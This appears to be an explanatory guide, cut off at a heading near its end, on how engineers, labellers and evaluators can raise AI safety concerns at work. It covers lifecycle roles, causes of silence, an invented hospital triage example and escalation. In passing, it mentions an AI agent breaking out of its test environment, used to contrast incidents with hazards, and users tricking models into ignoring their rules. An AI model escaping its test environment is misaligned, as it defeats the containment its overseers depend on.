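# How data practitioners and engineers can raise AI safety concerns inside their organisations

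## What counts as an AI safety concern, and who in a company can act on it

An AI safety concern is a good-faith belief that an AI system, or the way people build or use it, could harm people, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. The people who prepare the system's data, train it, test it or build a product around it are often the first to have such a concern, but few of them can resolve it alone. For example, a data engineer may find a fault in a dataset, but a product director decides whether to delay the launch until it is fixed. Raising a concern means telling someone with the authority to act on it.

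Good faith requires an honest and reasonable belief, which may turn out to be wrong. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), for instance, an employee acts in good faith if she reasonably believes that a safety problem needs more attention, but not if she passes on a claim she knows to be false.

People use the word "safety" to mean different things. In older branches of engineering, it means freedom from unacceptable risk of injury, or of damage to property or the environment. Some writers on AI use it for dangers to society as a whole. Software developers tend to mean something closer to their own work. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) analyses interviews with 16 people who build software on ready-made models. When asked an open question about "AI safety", they talked about hallucinations (fluent but false output), leaks of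 private data, biased or offensive answers, and users who trick a model into ignoring its rules. The interviewers steered people back when they strayed to subjects such as superintelligence, so the answers don't show that developers never worry about it. Two colleagues can agree that safety matters and have quite different harms in mind, so a concern is easier to act on when the person raising it says what the harm is and who would suffer it.

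### The practitioners and what they can see

Data engineers build the pipelines that collect, clean and store data. Data scientists analyse the data and choose how to measure success. Labellers mark up individual examples or rate a model's answers so that a model can learn from their judgements. Machine-learning engineers train and adjust the models. Product engineers connect a model to the software that customers use, and so decide in practice which files it can open and which actions it can take. Contractors may do any of these jobs while working for another firm, which affects where they should report first.

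Managers mostly see summaries, such as an average score, a launch date or a budget, while labellers see the individual records. A data engineer may know that a filter failed last month and that unchecked files went through. A data scientist may notice that elderly patients hardly appear in the data behind a medical model, a gap that a good average score can hide. The machine-learning engineer knows which training runs went badly and whether test questions leaked into the training data, which would make the scores unreliable. The product engineer may be the only person who knows that the system can send a payment without human confirmation.

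Managers in turn know things that practitioners do not. They may have received legal advice, or know about a contract that limits how a customer can use the system or a safeguard that another team is building. A practitioner's concern can therefore be reasonable but incomplete, and a good route for raising it gives the manager a chance to supply the missing facts.

### The life of an AI system

Gao and colleagues use a sequence of nine stages, which earlier researchers drew from the experience of teams at Microsoft: model requirements, data collection, cleaning, labelling, feature engineering (choosing and shaping the inputs from which a model learns), training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. *Appendix A* of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts the same work into design, development, deployment, and operation and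 monitoring, with testing throughout. NIST published the framework in 2023 and is now revising it. The framework describes tasks more than ranks, so the following account names the usual decision-makers, whose job titles differ from company to company.

At the requirements stage, a team decides what the system is for, who will use it and what it must never do. A product manager normally makes these decisions with whoever pays for the project. Objections are easiest to act on at this stage because nobody has built anything yet.

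During collection, cleaning and labelling, the head of a data team usually decides what goes into the dataset. Privacy and legal staff have a say when the data is about identifiable people. Labellers and data engineers see the most at this stage but tend to have the least authority.

A research or engineering lead decides how to train the model and when it is good enough to test. Evaluators then measure what the model can do and how it fails. NIST's *Audience* (2023), another chapter of the framework, recommends separating the people who build and use a model from those who verify and validate it. Otherwise, builders under a deadline would check their own work. Separation gives an evaluator independence but does not by itself give her power over the launch, and an executive may still release the system after she reports a failed test.

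A product executive generally decides whether to deploy a system, or put it into use. In larger companies, the executive makes this decision with a committee. Some companies set up a release gate, a point in development that a system may not go beyond until it has passed stated checks and a named person has signed off. Where no gate exists, it can be hard to find out who approved a release.

After release, an operations or product team watches how the system behaves, collects reports of errors and updates the model. The engineer on duty can often switch off a feature or restore an earlier version. Senior management decides whether to withdraw a product permanently. NIST assigns governance and oversight to the company's leadership and board of directors, who are above all of these people.

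Checks seem to be thinnest near the start of a project. Gao and colleagues also surveyed 86 practitioners, and concluded that developers were well aware of possible failures but often did too little about them while preparing a project and choosing a model. Developers said their main difficulty was a lack of concrete policy and guidance. The respondents were volunteers reporting on their own habits, mostly on systems whose failure would not endanger life, so the finding may not hold for hospitals or carmakers. For ordinary software companies, it suggests that an engineer who spots a problem early may find no existing check where she can raise it, and will have to start the conversation herself.

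### Frontier developers and companies that only deploy AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It controls every stage, from the training data to the monitoring of users, so it can change almost anything that worries its staff. It is also likely to employ people on alignment work, which aims to make a model do what its developers and users intend and to detect when it does not. Several frontier developers have published a safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that sets out which tests and safeguards their most capable models need. Staff can check a release against each requirement in the framework.

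Most companies that use AI don't train their own models. They buy or adapt a model that someone else has trained, so their AI lifecycle starts with procurement. NIST assigns procurement to people with financial, legal or policy authority, and a company can sign the contract before any engineer has tried the product. *AI Actors Across the AI Lifecycle*, the Center for Inclusive Change's public comment on a draft of the NIST framework, proposed separate stages for developers and buyers. The additions included procurement, the buyer's own deployment and grievance handling.

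An engineer at the buying company usually cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model, but she can ask for a different supplier, a narrower use, a filter on the output, a human check before the system acts, or no launch. She may also have to explain why the supplier's assurances are not enough. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, a developer and a deployer may judge the trustworthiness of the same system differently. For example, a supplier may have tested a chatbot on general questions and found it reliable, while a clinic plans to let it decide which patients see a doctor first.

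Companies that deploy AI from a supplier seldom publish a safety framework. An employee there has to base a concern on something else, such as a privacy policy, a security rule, a term in the supplier's contract or a law that governs the industry.

### Telling the categories apart

People in companies use several neighbouring terms loosely, and the differences have practical effects.

- **Misconduct** is behaviour that breaks a law or a company policy.
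- **Noncompliance** is a company's failure to do what its own published safety framework says it will do.
- **An incident** is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted limits.
- **A near miss** is an event that could have caused harm but did not, by luck or because a safeguard worked.

An AI safety concern doesn't require an incident or a near miss, because it can be about harm that hasn't happened yet. *The need for an effective AI incident reporting framework* gives the example of a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian, which is an incident. If the pedestrian had jumped clear, it would have been a near miss. An engineer who finds a fault in the braking software that could cause either outcome has a safety concern, even before the car is driven.

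Outside bodies define AI incidents slightly differently. *Name it to tame it*, an explanation of terms from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Potentially harmful events are "AI hazards". If an AI agent breaks out of its test environment but causes no harm, a company using the broader definition above would record an incident, while the OECD would class it as a hazard.

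Suppose a company's safety framework requires a test of whether each new model can help with cyberattacks, and a team releases a model without running it. This is noncompliance, and anyone who thinks the untested model could do harm also has a safety concern, even if there has been no incident. It is less clear whether there was misconduct. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its framework among AI safety concerns, but counts intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. By that definition, it would matter whether somebody skipped the test knowingly, which the engineer who noticed the gap can rarely tell. She can report which test is missing, for which version of the model, and leave the question of intent to others.

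Consider a tool that copies a person's voice from a short recording. Users tick a box to say that the speaker agreed, and nobody checks. Suppose the law allows this and the company has not promised to do more. An engineer who expects fraudsters to use the tool on elderly people has an AI safety concern, but none of the other concerns on the list. She has no policy to cite, so she has to persuade somebody that the risk is too high.

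The third case is a labeller, working for an outside firm, who opens a file of training data and finds medical records with patients' names. Somebody may have broken privacy law or company policy, which would be misconduct. It is also a safety concern, because a model can repeat parts of its training data to strangers. Under the OECD's definition, an incident may already have occurred, because harm includes breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. The labeller cannot know whether the patients consented or how the file arrived, but needs only to note the file's identifier and report it, without copying the records, which would spread the data further. OpenAI asks its outside workers to go to their own employer first if a concern about misconduct does not involve OpenAI employees and is not an emergency, but the labeller may not know whose employees put the file there.

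### Exit, voice, loyalty and whistleblowing

The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* gives the best-known account of what people can do when they dislike what their organisation is doing. His later summary, *Exit and voice* (Hirschman, 2008), defines exit as withdrawal from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as the attempt to improve it through communication. Loyalty is an attachment to the organisation that makes people slower to leave and readier to try voice first. The engineer with the voice-copying tool uses voice when she asks for a real consent check, and exit when she resigns or moves to another team. She can do both, in either order, or stay and say nothing. Workplace researchers use the term "employee voice" for speaking up at work to change something, as opposed to staying silent or leaving.

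Hirschman observed that the members who care most about an organisation's quality may be the first to leave, although they would also have complained most effectively. If the engineer leaves without explaining why, the company loses the person who understood the tool's weakness, and the tool stays as it was.

Whistleblowing is a special form of voice. *Organizational Dissidence*, a 1985 paper by Near and Miceli, gives the most widely used definition, in which current or former members of an organisation disclose illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control to people or organisations that may be able to do something about them. The whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice. An evaluator who uses her authority to block a release becomes a whistleblower only if others overrule her and she takes the matter further. Someone whose job requires reporting,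 such as an internal auditor, can still be a whistleblower.

Scholars disagreed about who must receive a disclosure for it to count as whistleblowing. Some counted only reports to outsiders, such as regulators or the press. Others included reports inside the organisation if they went beyond the immediate supervisor. Near and Miceli included both kinds, partly because nobody had yet compared them. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* calls the inside kind "internal reporting", a gentler term that may suit staff who want a problem fixed without publicity.

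The voice-copying tool is a hard case for this definition. Near and Miceli exclude attempts to change an organisation's legitimate actions, meaning those that its members and society accept as within its authority. By that test, the engineer is only disagreeing with a business decision. Yet they also include immoral practices, and concede that legitimacy depends on who is judging. Their example is that some firms once required employees to buy the firm's products, a rule that stopped being legitimate when employees refused to accept it. Views of an AI product can shift in the same way, and faster than the law. For AI, it is more useful to define whistleblowing as a current or former insider telling someone who can act, inside or outside the organisation, about wrongdoing or danger. This definition covers the engineer's case because it includes danger, but it does not give her legal protection,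 which in many places depends on a breach of law.

### How the category decides the route

When someone reports misconduct, an investigator can collect documents, interview people and reach a finding on whether somebody broke a rule. A safety concern calls for a judgement about risk, on which competent people may differ. OpenAI accordingly has investigation teams look into misconduct, while its Compliance team and subject experts review safety concerns. They check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and can pass the concern to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation, and it may conclude that the right people have already decided.

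A concern reported under the wrong category can get a correct answer that leaves the problem unsolved. If the engineer reports the voice-copying tool as misconduct, an investigator will find that no one broke a rule and close the file. If someone raises the skipped cyberattack test as a technical worry in a launch meeting, people can end up debating whether the test is worth the delay, although the company settled that question when it published its framework. The labeller's discovery belongs with the people who handle privacy breaches, and could wait for weeks if it is reported as a data-quality error. Practitioners don't have to classify a problem perfectly before they raise it. OpenAI tells staff who are unsure whether something is misconduct to report it anyway, and the same facts can properly go to two places.

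Practitioners can raise a concern through six routes, though not every company offers all of them. The most immediate is everyday technical argument with colleagues and a manager. Incident records document what happened, including near misses, so that others can look for patterns. Release checks can hold a system back until somebody has answered the concern. A formal channel is a company's official system for receiving, tracking and answering reports, often with an anonymous option. Colleagues can also act jointly, and when the internal routes fail, a person can report to an outside authority. Escalation and retaliation can happen on any of these routes. Escalation means moving a concern to someone with more authority because the first person could not or would not settle it. Retaliation means any adverse treatment of a person because they raised a concern, from dismissal to exclusion from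 meetings.

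## Why people who notice a problem often say nothing

Silence at work means having a concern and choosing not to tell anyone who could act on it. When an engineer says nothing in a launch meeting, her manager can't tell whether she agrees with the launch, has missed the problem, or has noticed it and decided to keep quiet. Silence can also be partial, as when she complains only to a friend, or raises the problem once, gets no answer and lets it drop.

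Many people in the software industry do have concerns. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners through Prolific, a paid survey website, in August 2024 and January 2025. About 57% reported ethical issues in their employer's software, which the researchers defined as any practice, decision or feature that could harm users or society. Of the 181 people who answered a further question, 38% said someone at work had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. The survey covered all kinds of software, and the respondents were not a random sample.

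Researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo found a similar figure when they asked a different question. According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), more than half of the 421 developers in their 2024 survey had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company. Some of those developers may have objected and been overruled, so the figure does not show how many stayed silent. Perrigo's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (2024) describes a report commissioned by the US government that also found significant worries about safety among staff at leading AI laboratories.

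People with a concern keep quiet for at least five reasons. They may fear punishment, believe that speaking is futile, doubt their own evidence, lack the power to change anything, or not know whom to tell. Each reason has a different remedy.

### Fear of punishment

People who fear speaking up often worry about consequences milder than dismissal, such as a lost promotion or a reputation for being difficult. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, give the fullest account of this in AI work. They approached more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. They also spent about 40 hours observing talks and workshops. Many people declined to be interviewed, citing non-disclosure agreements, legal advice or privacy, and four of those who agreed would not let the interviewer record them, so the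 study may be missing the most frightened people.

Ali and colleagues found that individuals bore the risk of raising a problem, because most companies had no fixed procedure that would raise it for them. One interviewee, whom they call Sam, said it was risky to be "very loud about putting more brakes on it". Another, Dave, had started his company's AI ethics work and then left. He expected to discover a fault just before or after a launch and have to blow the whistle, and he saw no protection for himself if he did. Interviewees also said that people from marginalised backgrounds felt this pressure more. Many mentioned AI researcher Timnit Gebru's departure from Google, which suggests that people learn what is dangerous partly by watching what happens to others.

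People who pursue a concern can end up worse off even when nobody means to punish them. Companies tended to judge staff on launch dates and on measures such as revenue or monthly users, so an engineer who spent weeks investigating a possible harm could have less to show at her next review. This can discourage her as much as retaliation would.

Fear also affects employees who only use AI. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports on research by Writer, a company that sells AI systems to businesses. Of the employees in the research, 28% had seen AI tools produce output that was dangerously wrong, unethical or biased, and three in ten did not feel safe reporting such behaviour for fear of retaliation. The second figure measures how employees felt about reporting, so the two cannot be combined into a share of problems that went unreported.

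### Futility and lack of power

Futility, the belief that speaking will change nothing, is different from lack of power, which is a fact about someone's position. A junior engineer may have no authority over a launch and still expect her manager to listen, while a senior engineer may have given up after several refusals. Lack of power often leads to a sense of futility, because people who have watched their advice fail stop giving it.

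The people Ali and colleagues interviewed mostly had friendly co-workers. Engineers and product managers said they wanted to help, then ran out of time. Product managers controlled the budget and the schedule, and senior leaders set launch dates with investors in mind. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice-president would back her team if that meant getting in the way of somebody's launch. Teams often asked for advice only after they had trained the model, which left little time to change it before launch. Outside experts have the same difficulty. In an earlier survey of algorithm auditors, which Ali and colleagues cite, 80% said they had made recommendations that the client did not implement.

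Olson and colleagues put numbers on influence. They asked further questions of the 123 respondents who had reported ethical issues, with these results:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Felt that their opinions on ethical issues were valued | 61% (75 of 123) |
| Could rarely or never intervene when they noticed an issue | 25% (30 of 121) |
| Rarely or never gave their view to more senior colleagues | 19% (23 of 122) |
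| Said their view rarely or never influenced the final product | 27% (31 of 116) |

Most of these people spoke to someone senior at least some of the time. Those who did so more often tended to report more influence, with a rank correlation of 0.585, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect match. People may keep speaking up because they see results, persistence may increase their influence, or people in senior jobs may both speak up more and have more influence. A single survey cannot separate these explanations.

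In Olson and colleagues' survey, women were more likely than men to say that their opinions were valued and that they shared them with senior colleagues, and Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to say that their opinions were valued and had influenced the product. This appears to contradict the earlier study by Ali and colleagues, whose interviewees thought that marginalised people ran greater risks. However, the survey sample consisted largely of white men from richer countries and Black women from poorer ones, so the effects of gender, race and country are almost impossible to separate. People can also feel valued and still run a risk. The two studies also covered different jobs and workplaces. Ali and colleagues mostly interviewed specialists at large technology firms whose job was to question products, while the survey reached developers, testers and project managers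 at more than 100 companies.

Even relatively powerful engineers often lacked the power to resolve their ethical concerns, Widder, Zhen and colleagues found in *It's about power* (2023). They collected concerns from 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees on five continents, including contractors and people at non-profit organisations and firms outside the technology industry, and let them say for themselves what worried them. Insecure personal circumstances and company incentives limited what people tried. Someone who cannot afford to lose a month's salary has less room to object than a colleague in the same job who has savings.

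Rakova and colleagues described related obstacles in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), an interview study of industry practitioners. Responsible-AI work often depended on individual initiative, and companies' performance measures gave employees little credit for it. Employees can therefore have little to gain professionally from such work, even when their organisation publicly approves of it.

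### Doubt about the evidence

People who notice something that looks wrong may say nothing because they aren't sure that it is real, serious or theirs to judge. Such doubts are understandable. Only about a third of respondents to a question from Olson and colleagues said it was always clear how their code would affect users. Gao and colleagues found that poor documentation and gaps in knowledge made it harder for developers who build on ready-made models to prevent failures. An engineer who doesn't know how a supplier trained a model may be unable to tell whether one strange answer is a fluke.

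Companies can add to the doubt by setting a very high standard of proof. James, whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, had interned at a company whose business depended on keeping users engaged. His team had to prove that the platform caused harm in real life and that ignoring this harm would lose the company more money than slowing the product down. He saw no evidence that strong while he was there, and the company's data systems were poorly suited to finding it, so work on engagement continued by default. Engineers who received tools for checking whether a model treated groups fairly similarly asked what score they had to reach. Often nobody could tell them, because neither the law nor research had settled on one.

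An engineer who notices something wrong may doubt her own judgment, and that doubt may be justified, because managers often know things she does not. It becomes a problem when she treats it as a reason not to ask, since a question would let someone else check whether her concern is right.

People also doubt whether they are allowed to raise the kind of concern they have. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied how free team members feel to criticise what their team is doing, which they call the "license to critique". They recruited 16 people in three company teams and one activist group. Each team spent an hour and a half playing *What Could Go Wrong?*, a card game in which players match an automated product, such as food delivery by robot, with a type of user or an unexpected event and discuss the possible harm. They then interviewed all but one of the players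 about how the game compared with real discussions at work.

Ideas about the discussion's proper "scope" and differences of power within the group limited which concerns people felt able to raise. The game widened the conversation, but Widder and colleagues thought it was unlikely to change products directly. The study had few participants, all of whom had discussed AI ethics with their teammates before, so it can explain how a concern comes to seem out of place but not how often this happens.

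Widder and colleagues also discuss a disagreement about whether official lists of ethical principles help people speak up. In earlier research by Madaio and colleagues, some workers feared that speaking up for fairness would get them "labeled a troublemaker", and a checklist seemed able to help them raise the issues on it. Critics reply that a list can make concerns that aren't on it look illegitimate, especially the question of whether to build a product at all. Both effects can occur in the same company. If the company's list included fairness, the engineer with the voice-copying tool would find it easy to mention accent bias, but harder to say that the tool will mostly help fraudsters.

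### No obvious recipient

Even a confident person needs someone to report a problem to. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers at large technology firms through their own networks, and six replied. Only one of the six had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. The sample is too small to represent the industry, but product managers are the people such a team most needs to reach. Elsewhere in the study, a director said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team because each product team had its own standards and reviewed its own launches.

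Staff also lose the people they could raise concerns with when their company reorganises. The companies in the study reorganised often because they believed frequent changes would make them faster, and each change broke up relationships that ethics staff had taken months to build. James had three managers in a three-month internship. If he had raised a concern with the first, it would have been dropped unless the second heard about it.

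Contractors have the least information to act on. A labeller who finds medical records in a training file may not have access to the client's staff directory, and may assume that the client already knows. If several labellers find the same records and each assumes that another has reported them, nobody will.

### What psychological safety can and cannot explain

The organisational researcher Amy Edmondson gave the standard account of why people speak up in some teams and not in others. In her 1999 paper *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, she defined psychological safety as a belief shared by members of a team that they can safely take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake, asking a basic question or disagreeing with the boss. This is different from friendliness or comfort, since members of a close team may avoid disagreement because they like one another.

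Edmondson studied 51 teams in a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety engaged in more learning behaviour, such as seeking feedback and discussing errors, and teams that did more of this tended to perform better. The study compared teams within a single company and did not assign them to different conditions, so it is weaker evidence that managers can improve performance by raising psychological safety.

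In Amy Edmondson's study of drug errors in hospitals, units with more open leadership recorded more errors, apparently because nurses were more willing to report them. A data team that reports ten problems a month may therefore be safer than one that reports none.

Psychological safety helps predict whether someone will tell her coworkers "I think this filter failed", but not whether she is right or whether anyone will fix the filter. It is a property of a team, so an engineer may speak freely to her own manager and still say nothing to the executive who decides on the launch. Many of Ali and colleagues' interviewees were in roughly this position, with agreeable colleagues but little support from above. Encouraging them to speak in meetings would do little unless somebody also gave them time, money or authority.

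### The survey in which 82% of AI workers had kept quiet

In October 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a much higher rate of silence, from a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency. In the survey, 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once.

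The survey question was broader than the headline, so the survey does not show how often people keep quiet about safety. The 82% would include someone who said nothing when a sales director exaggerated a chatbot's accuracy, even if she saw no danger to anyone. Such cases may be quite common, since nearly one in four respondents thought their company overstated its claims about AI.

The result also includes anyone who had ever kept quiet, so an engineer who has raised nine concerns and kept quiet about the tenth gives the same answer as one who has never spoken up. It therefore doesn't contradict Olson and colleagues, who asked about a habit and found that 19% of people with an ethical issue rarely or never told senior colleagues. Most people could usually speak up and still have held back once.

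Asked why they had stayed silent, 42% of respondents said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% said they feared losing equity, meaning their shares in the company. The question's wording had already suggested one reason by mentioning professional risk. Between 18% and 58% gave neither reason, depending on how many gave both, though they may have had other fears.

Whether the 82% figure holds for AI workers in general depends on how many people answered and how the agency recruited them. People who already worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it, and 72% of the respondents said they would support a pause on AI capabilities. Anyone quoting the figure should check both details first. Without them, it supports only the claim that some people who work on AI have kept quiet and say that fear for their careers was a reason.

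### Is silence mainly fear?

Fear is one cause. It appears in the interviews with responsible-AI staff, in the research on employees who use AI and in the October 2026 survey. But none of these studies had a representative group of practitioners choose among all five causes, so none can show that fear is the main one. Ali and colleagues studied organisational barriers and found three besides personal risk: pressure to launch, measures that left out ethics and constant reorganisation. A question limited to silence due to professional risk cannot identify people who stayed silent for another reason.

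Olson and colleagues' results also suggest that fear alone does not explain silence. Thirty respondents could rarely or never intervene, but only 23 rarely or never spoke to senior colleagues, so at least a few people with little or no power to change the software spoke anyway. The difference is small, and the survey did not measure fear directly. Although 82% of respondents were comfortable sharing information about ethical issues, they were sharing it with researchers in an anonymous survey, which is weak evidence of how they would feel telling a boss.

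The causes also interact. Suppose an engineer is deciding whether to object to a launch. She multiplies the harm she could prevent by her chance of preventing it, and weighs the result against the risk to her career. People rarely calculate like this, but the example shows why a remedy for one cause can fail. If she has almost no chance of success, even a small risk to her career is enough to keep her quiet, and she may truthfully say that she was afraid. Halving that risk might not change her decision, but a realistic chance of delaying the launch might.

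The most defensible conclusion is that fear is a major reason people say nothing, especially those whose job is to deliver bad news. A remedy that deals only with fear would probably fail, because people also stay silent when they think speaking up is futile or when they lack power. Doubt and having no one to tell have been studied less, but are probably easier to fix.

### Which causes each route could remove

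The six routes for raising a concern deal with different causes of silence, and each can leave others untouched.

| Route | Causes it could reduce | What can still keep people quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday technical argument | Doubt, because colleagues can check the evidence | The manager has no authority over the decision |
| Incident records | Doubt, because one odd event can be compared with others | Nobody reads the records or acts on them |
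| Release checks | Lack of power and no obvious recipient, because a named person has to answer before launch | The concern falls outside the listed checks |
| Formal channel | No obvious recipient, and some fear if reports can be anonymous | Earlier reports received no answer |
| Joint action | Fear and lack of power, because the group shares the risk and is harder to ignore | People cannot find colleagues who agree |
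| Report to an outside authority | Lack of power, if the authority can compel the company to act | The law does not protect the person reporting |

A company that wants to hear more concerns should therefore find out why its staff keep quiet before it chooses a remedy. A hotline would be of little use to the engineer whose manager heard her concern and launched anyway. The labeller with the medical records might only need to know whom to contact.

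## Raising a concern in everyday work

Most AI safety concerns begin as unease, which is hard for a manager to act on. If an engineer tells a launch meeting that she is "a bit worried about the data", people may nod and move on. If she instead asks the product director to decide by Thursday whether to delay the launch until someone has checked 500 files, the director has to agree, refuse or ask for more information. Even a refusal helps her more than a nod, because it comes with a reason she can examine.

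Raising a concern in everyday work requires only a colleague or manager who can act on it, not a hotline or committee. It also gives other people an early chance to show that the concern is mistaken.

### The parts of a written concern

A written concern can be one paragraph long, but it should cover seven things. Suppose a data engineer discovers that the filter for removing personal details from training files has failed.

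1. What she observed. On 3 March the filter stopped with an error, and 12,000 files went into the training set unchecked. She gives these facts before any interpretation, because colleagues can dispute "the data is unsafe" without ever looking at the files.
2. How to reproduce it. She names the version of the dataset and the log that shows the error, so that a colleague can find the same thing. For a fault that comes and goes, she would say how many times she tried and how often it appeared.
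3. Who could be harmed. The people at risk are those whose details are in the files, since the model might repeat them to strangers. They may never use the product, so "users" would be the wrong word.
4. How likely the harm is, and how severe. These are separate judgements. A leak may be improbable and still be very serious for someone who is hiding from a violent former partner.
5. What is uncertain. She has not opened the files and does not know how many contain personal details. If she admits this, her manager knows what to find out next.
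6. What decision she wants. She asks the team to check a random sample of 500 files before training continues.
7. Who should decide, and by when. She names the head of training and asks for an answer before the run starts on Monday, because removing the data afterwards would mean training the model again.

A written concern should include a request and a deadline, because otherwise a reader can agree with it and do nothing. The deadline should come from a real event, since colleagues soon learn to ignore deadlines invented to create pressure.

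### Where to raise it

Code review is a good place to raise a concern about specific lines of code. Another engineer reads each change before it enters the shared codebase and can usually withhold approval. If a change lets an AI assistant send payments without confirmation, the reviewer can stop it in minutes. A concern about whether the assistant should handle payments at all is better raised elsewhere, because the engineer who wrote the code rarely decides that.

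That question belongs in the design document, the written plan a team circulates before it builds anything. The responsible-AI staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had good experiences when teams consulted them this early. One interviewee, Gabriel, thought that engaging earlier would have prevented most of the anger his late suggestions caused.

In an experiment review, a team looks at the results of a training run or a trial and decides what to do next. This is a good place to point out that the test left out a group of people, or that a measure of success hides a harm. The launch meeting comes last and brings together the people with authority, but they are under the most pressure then to approve the launch. An engineer who sends her concern to the decision-maker a day or two beforehand gives that person time to think and avoids an argument in front of others.

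Labellers may not have access to any of these places. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in companies and found that labellers had few channels for raising problems, and that tight deadlines and outside vendors kept them away from the AI teams. A labeller can still write the same paragraph, send it to her supervisor and ask who at the client company will receive it.

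### A worked example: the triage model

In this invented example, a hospital group plans to use a model that reads patients' descriptions of their symptoms and marks each case as urgent or non-urgent. An evaluator tests the model on cases that doctors have judged urgent and counts how many it misses.

| Patients | Urgent cases tested | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 400 | 20 | 5% | 3.3 to 7.6% |
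| Other patients | 60 | 9 | 15% | 8.1 to 26.1% |

The intervals show how far chance could have moved the results. They come from the Wilson method, which would capture the true miss rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests. It copes better with small samples than the simplest textbook formula does:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed miss rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the second group, p is 0.15 and n is 60. The formula gives 0.171 plus or minus 0.090, an interval of 8.1% to 26.1%.

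The hospitals expect 2,000 urgent cases a year among patients who are not native speakers. The model would miss 300 of these at a 15% miss rate, compared with 100 at the native speakers' rate of 5%. The difference is about 200 extra misses a year.

The weakness of the finding is its small sample of 60 cases. At a 5% miss rate the evaluator would have expected three misses, so her finding depends on six additional patients. Newcombe's method, a standard way of combining two Wilson intervals, gives a gap of between about 2.6 and 21.3 percentage points, or roughly 50 to 425 extra misses a year. A real gap is likely, but its size is still uncertain.

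The calculation also accounts only for chance. All 60 patients may have come from one clinic, or they may have been older than the native speakers. A missed case also doesn't always lead to an injury, since a receptionist might notice that someone looks very ill. The test doesn't explain why the model does worse, either. Its training data may have included few non-native speakers. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at Australia's national science agency. One of them warned that a model trained on little data can give "some really weird results" on an unusual case.

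Sixty cases would be weak grounds for cancelling the launch, but 200 possible misses are too many to ignore. A proportionate request would be for nurses to check everyone in this group whom the model marks as non-urgent until doctors have labelled more cases. Nurses would have to check all of these patients because nobody knows in advance which ones the model has missed.

The evaluator should also say when the review would end. With 400 labelled cases and the same 15% miss rate, the interval would narrow to about 12 to 19%. Reaching 400 cases would take 340 more urgent cases, or about two months of data. If the hospitals launched without the check and the gap really was 10 points, the model would miss about 34 extra patients in that time.

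Her memo to the product director could read:

> Please decide by noon on Thursday 12 March whether nurses will check every non-native speaker the triage model marks as non-urgent, starting with the launch on Monday 16 March. In last week's test, version 2.3 missed 20 of 400 urgent cases among native speakers (5%) and 9 of 60 among non-native speakers (15%). You can reproduce this by running the evaluation script with the language filter on. A patient the model misses waits in the ordinary queue, which could be fatal with a stroke or sepsis. We expect about 2,000 urgent cases a year among non-native speakers, so a 10-point gap would mean about 200 extra misses a year. Because the test included only 60 of these cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 26%. I don't know why the model does worse for this group. I suggest we keep the check until we have 400 labelled cases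 from non-native speakers, which should take about two months, and then review it. I don't know how many nurse hours the check would take, but Operations can estimate that from last month's figures. If you decide against it, please tell me why so I can put the reason in the launch record.

The evaluator puts the request first because a busy director may not read to the end. She does not call the model racist or her colleagues careless, because neither claim would help the director decide about the nurses.

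### If the answer is no

Suppose the director refuses because the hospitals are short of nurses, and offers a weekly check of sampled cases instead. This may be a reasonable answer, based on facts the evaluator did not have. If she still disagrees, she can add an entry to the launch record: "Evaluation recommended a nurse check for patients who are not native speakers. The product director decided on a weekly sample because of staffing. We will reconsider on 16 April, or sooner if the sample contains a missed emergency." She can then ask the director to confirm that the entry is accurate.

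A record like this lets her keep working on the launch without appearing to agree with it. It also sets out what would reopen the question, so she doesn't have to start the argument over. She should keep to facts the director would accept and leave patients' details out of her own notes.

If the date passes without an answer, she can send one reminder and then escalate. It is usually best to tell the director first and propose a joint question, such as "We disagree about whether a weekly sample is enough. Can we ask the medical director?" The person she escalates to should receive the original memo and a fair account of the director's reasons. That person need not be the director's boss, because a medical director can better judge a risk to patients and a privacy officer can better judge a data leak.

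The evaluator can stop escalating when someone with the right authority has understood the risk and given a reason that addresses it, even if she would have chosen differently. It makes sense to continue if the reply deals only with the schedule, or if new evidence arrives. She can go around her manager when his own conduct is the problem, or when people could be hurt before he replies.

### Issue selling

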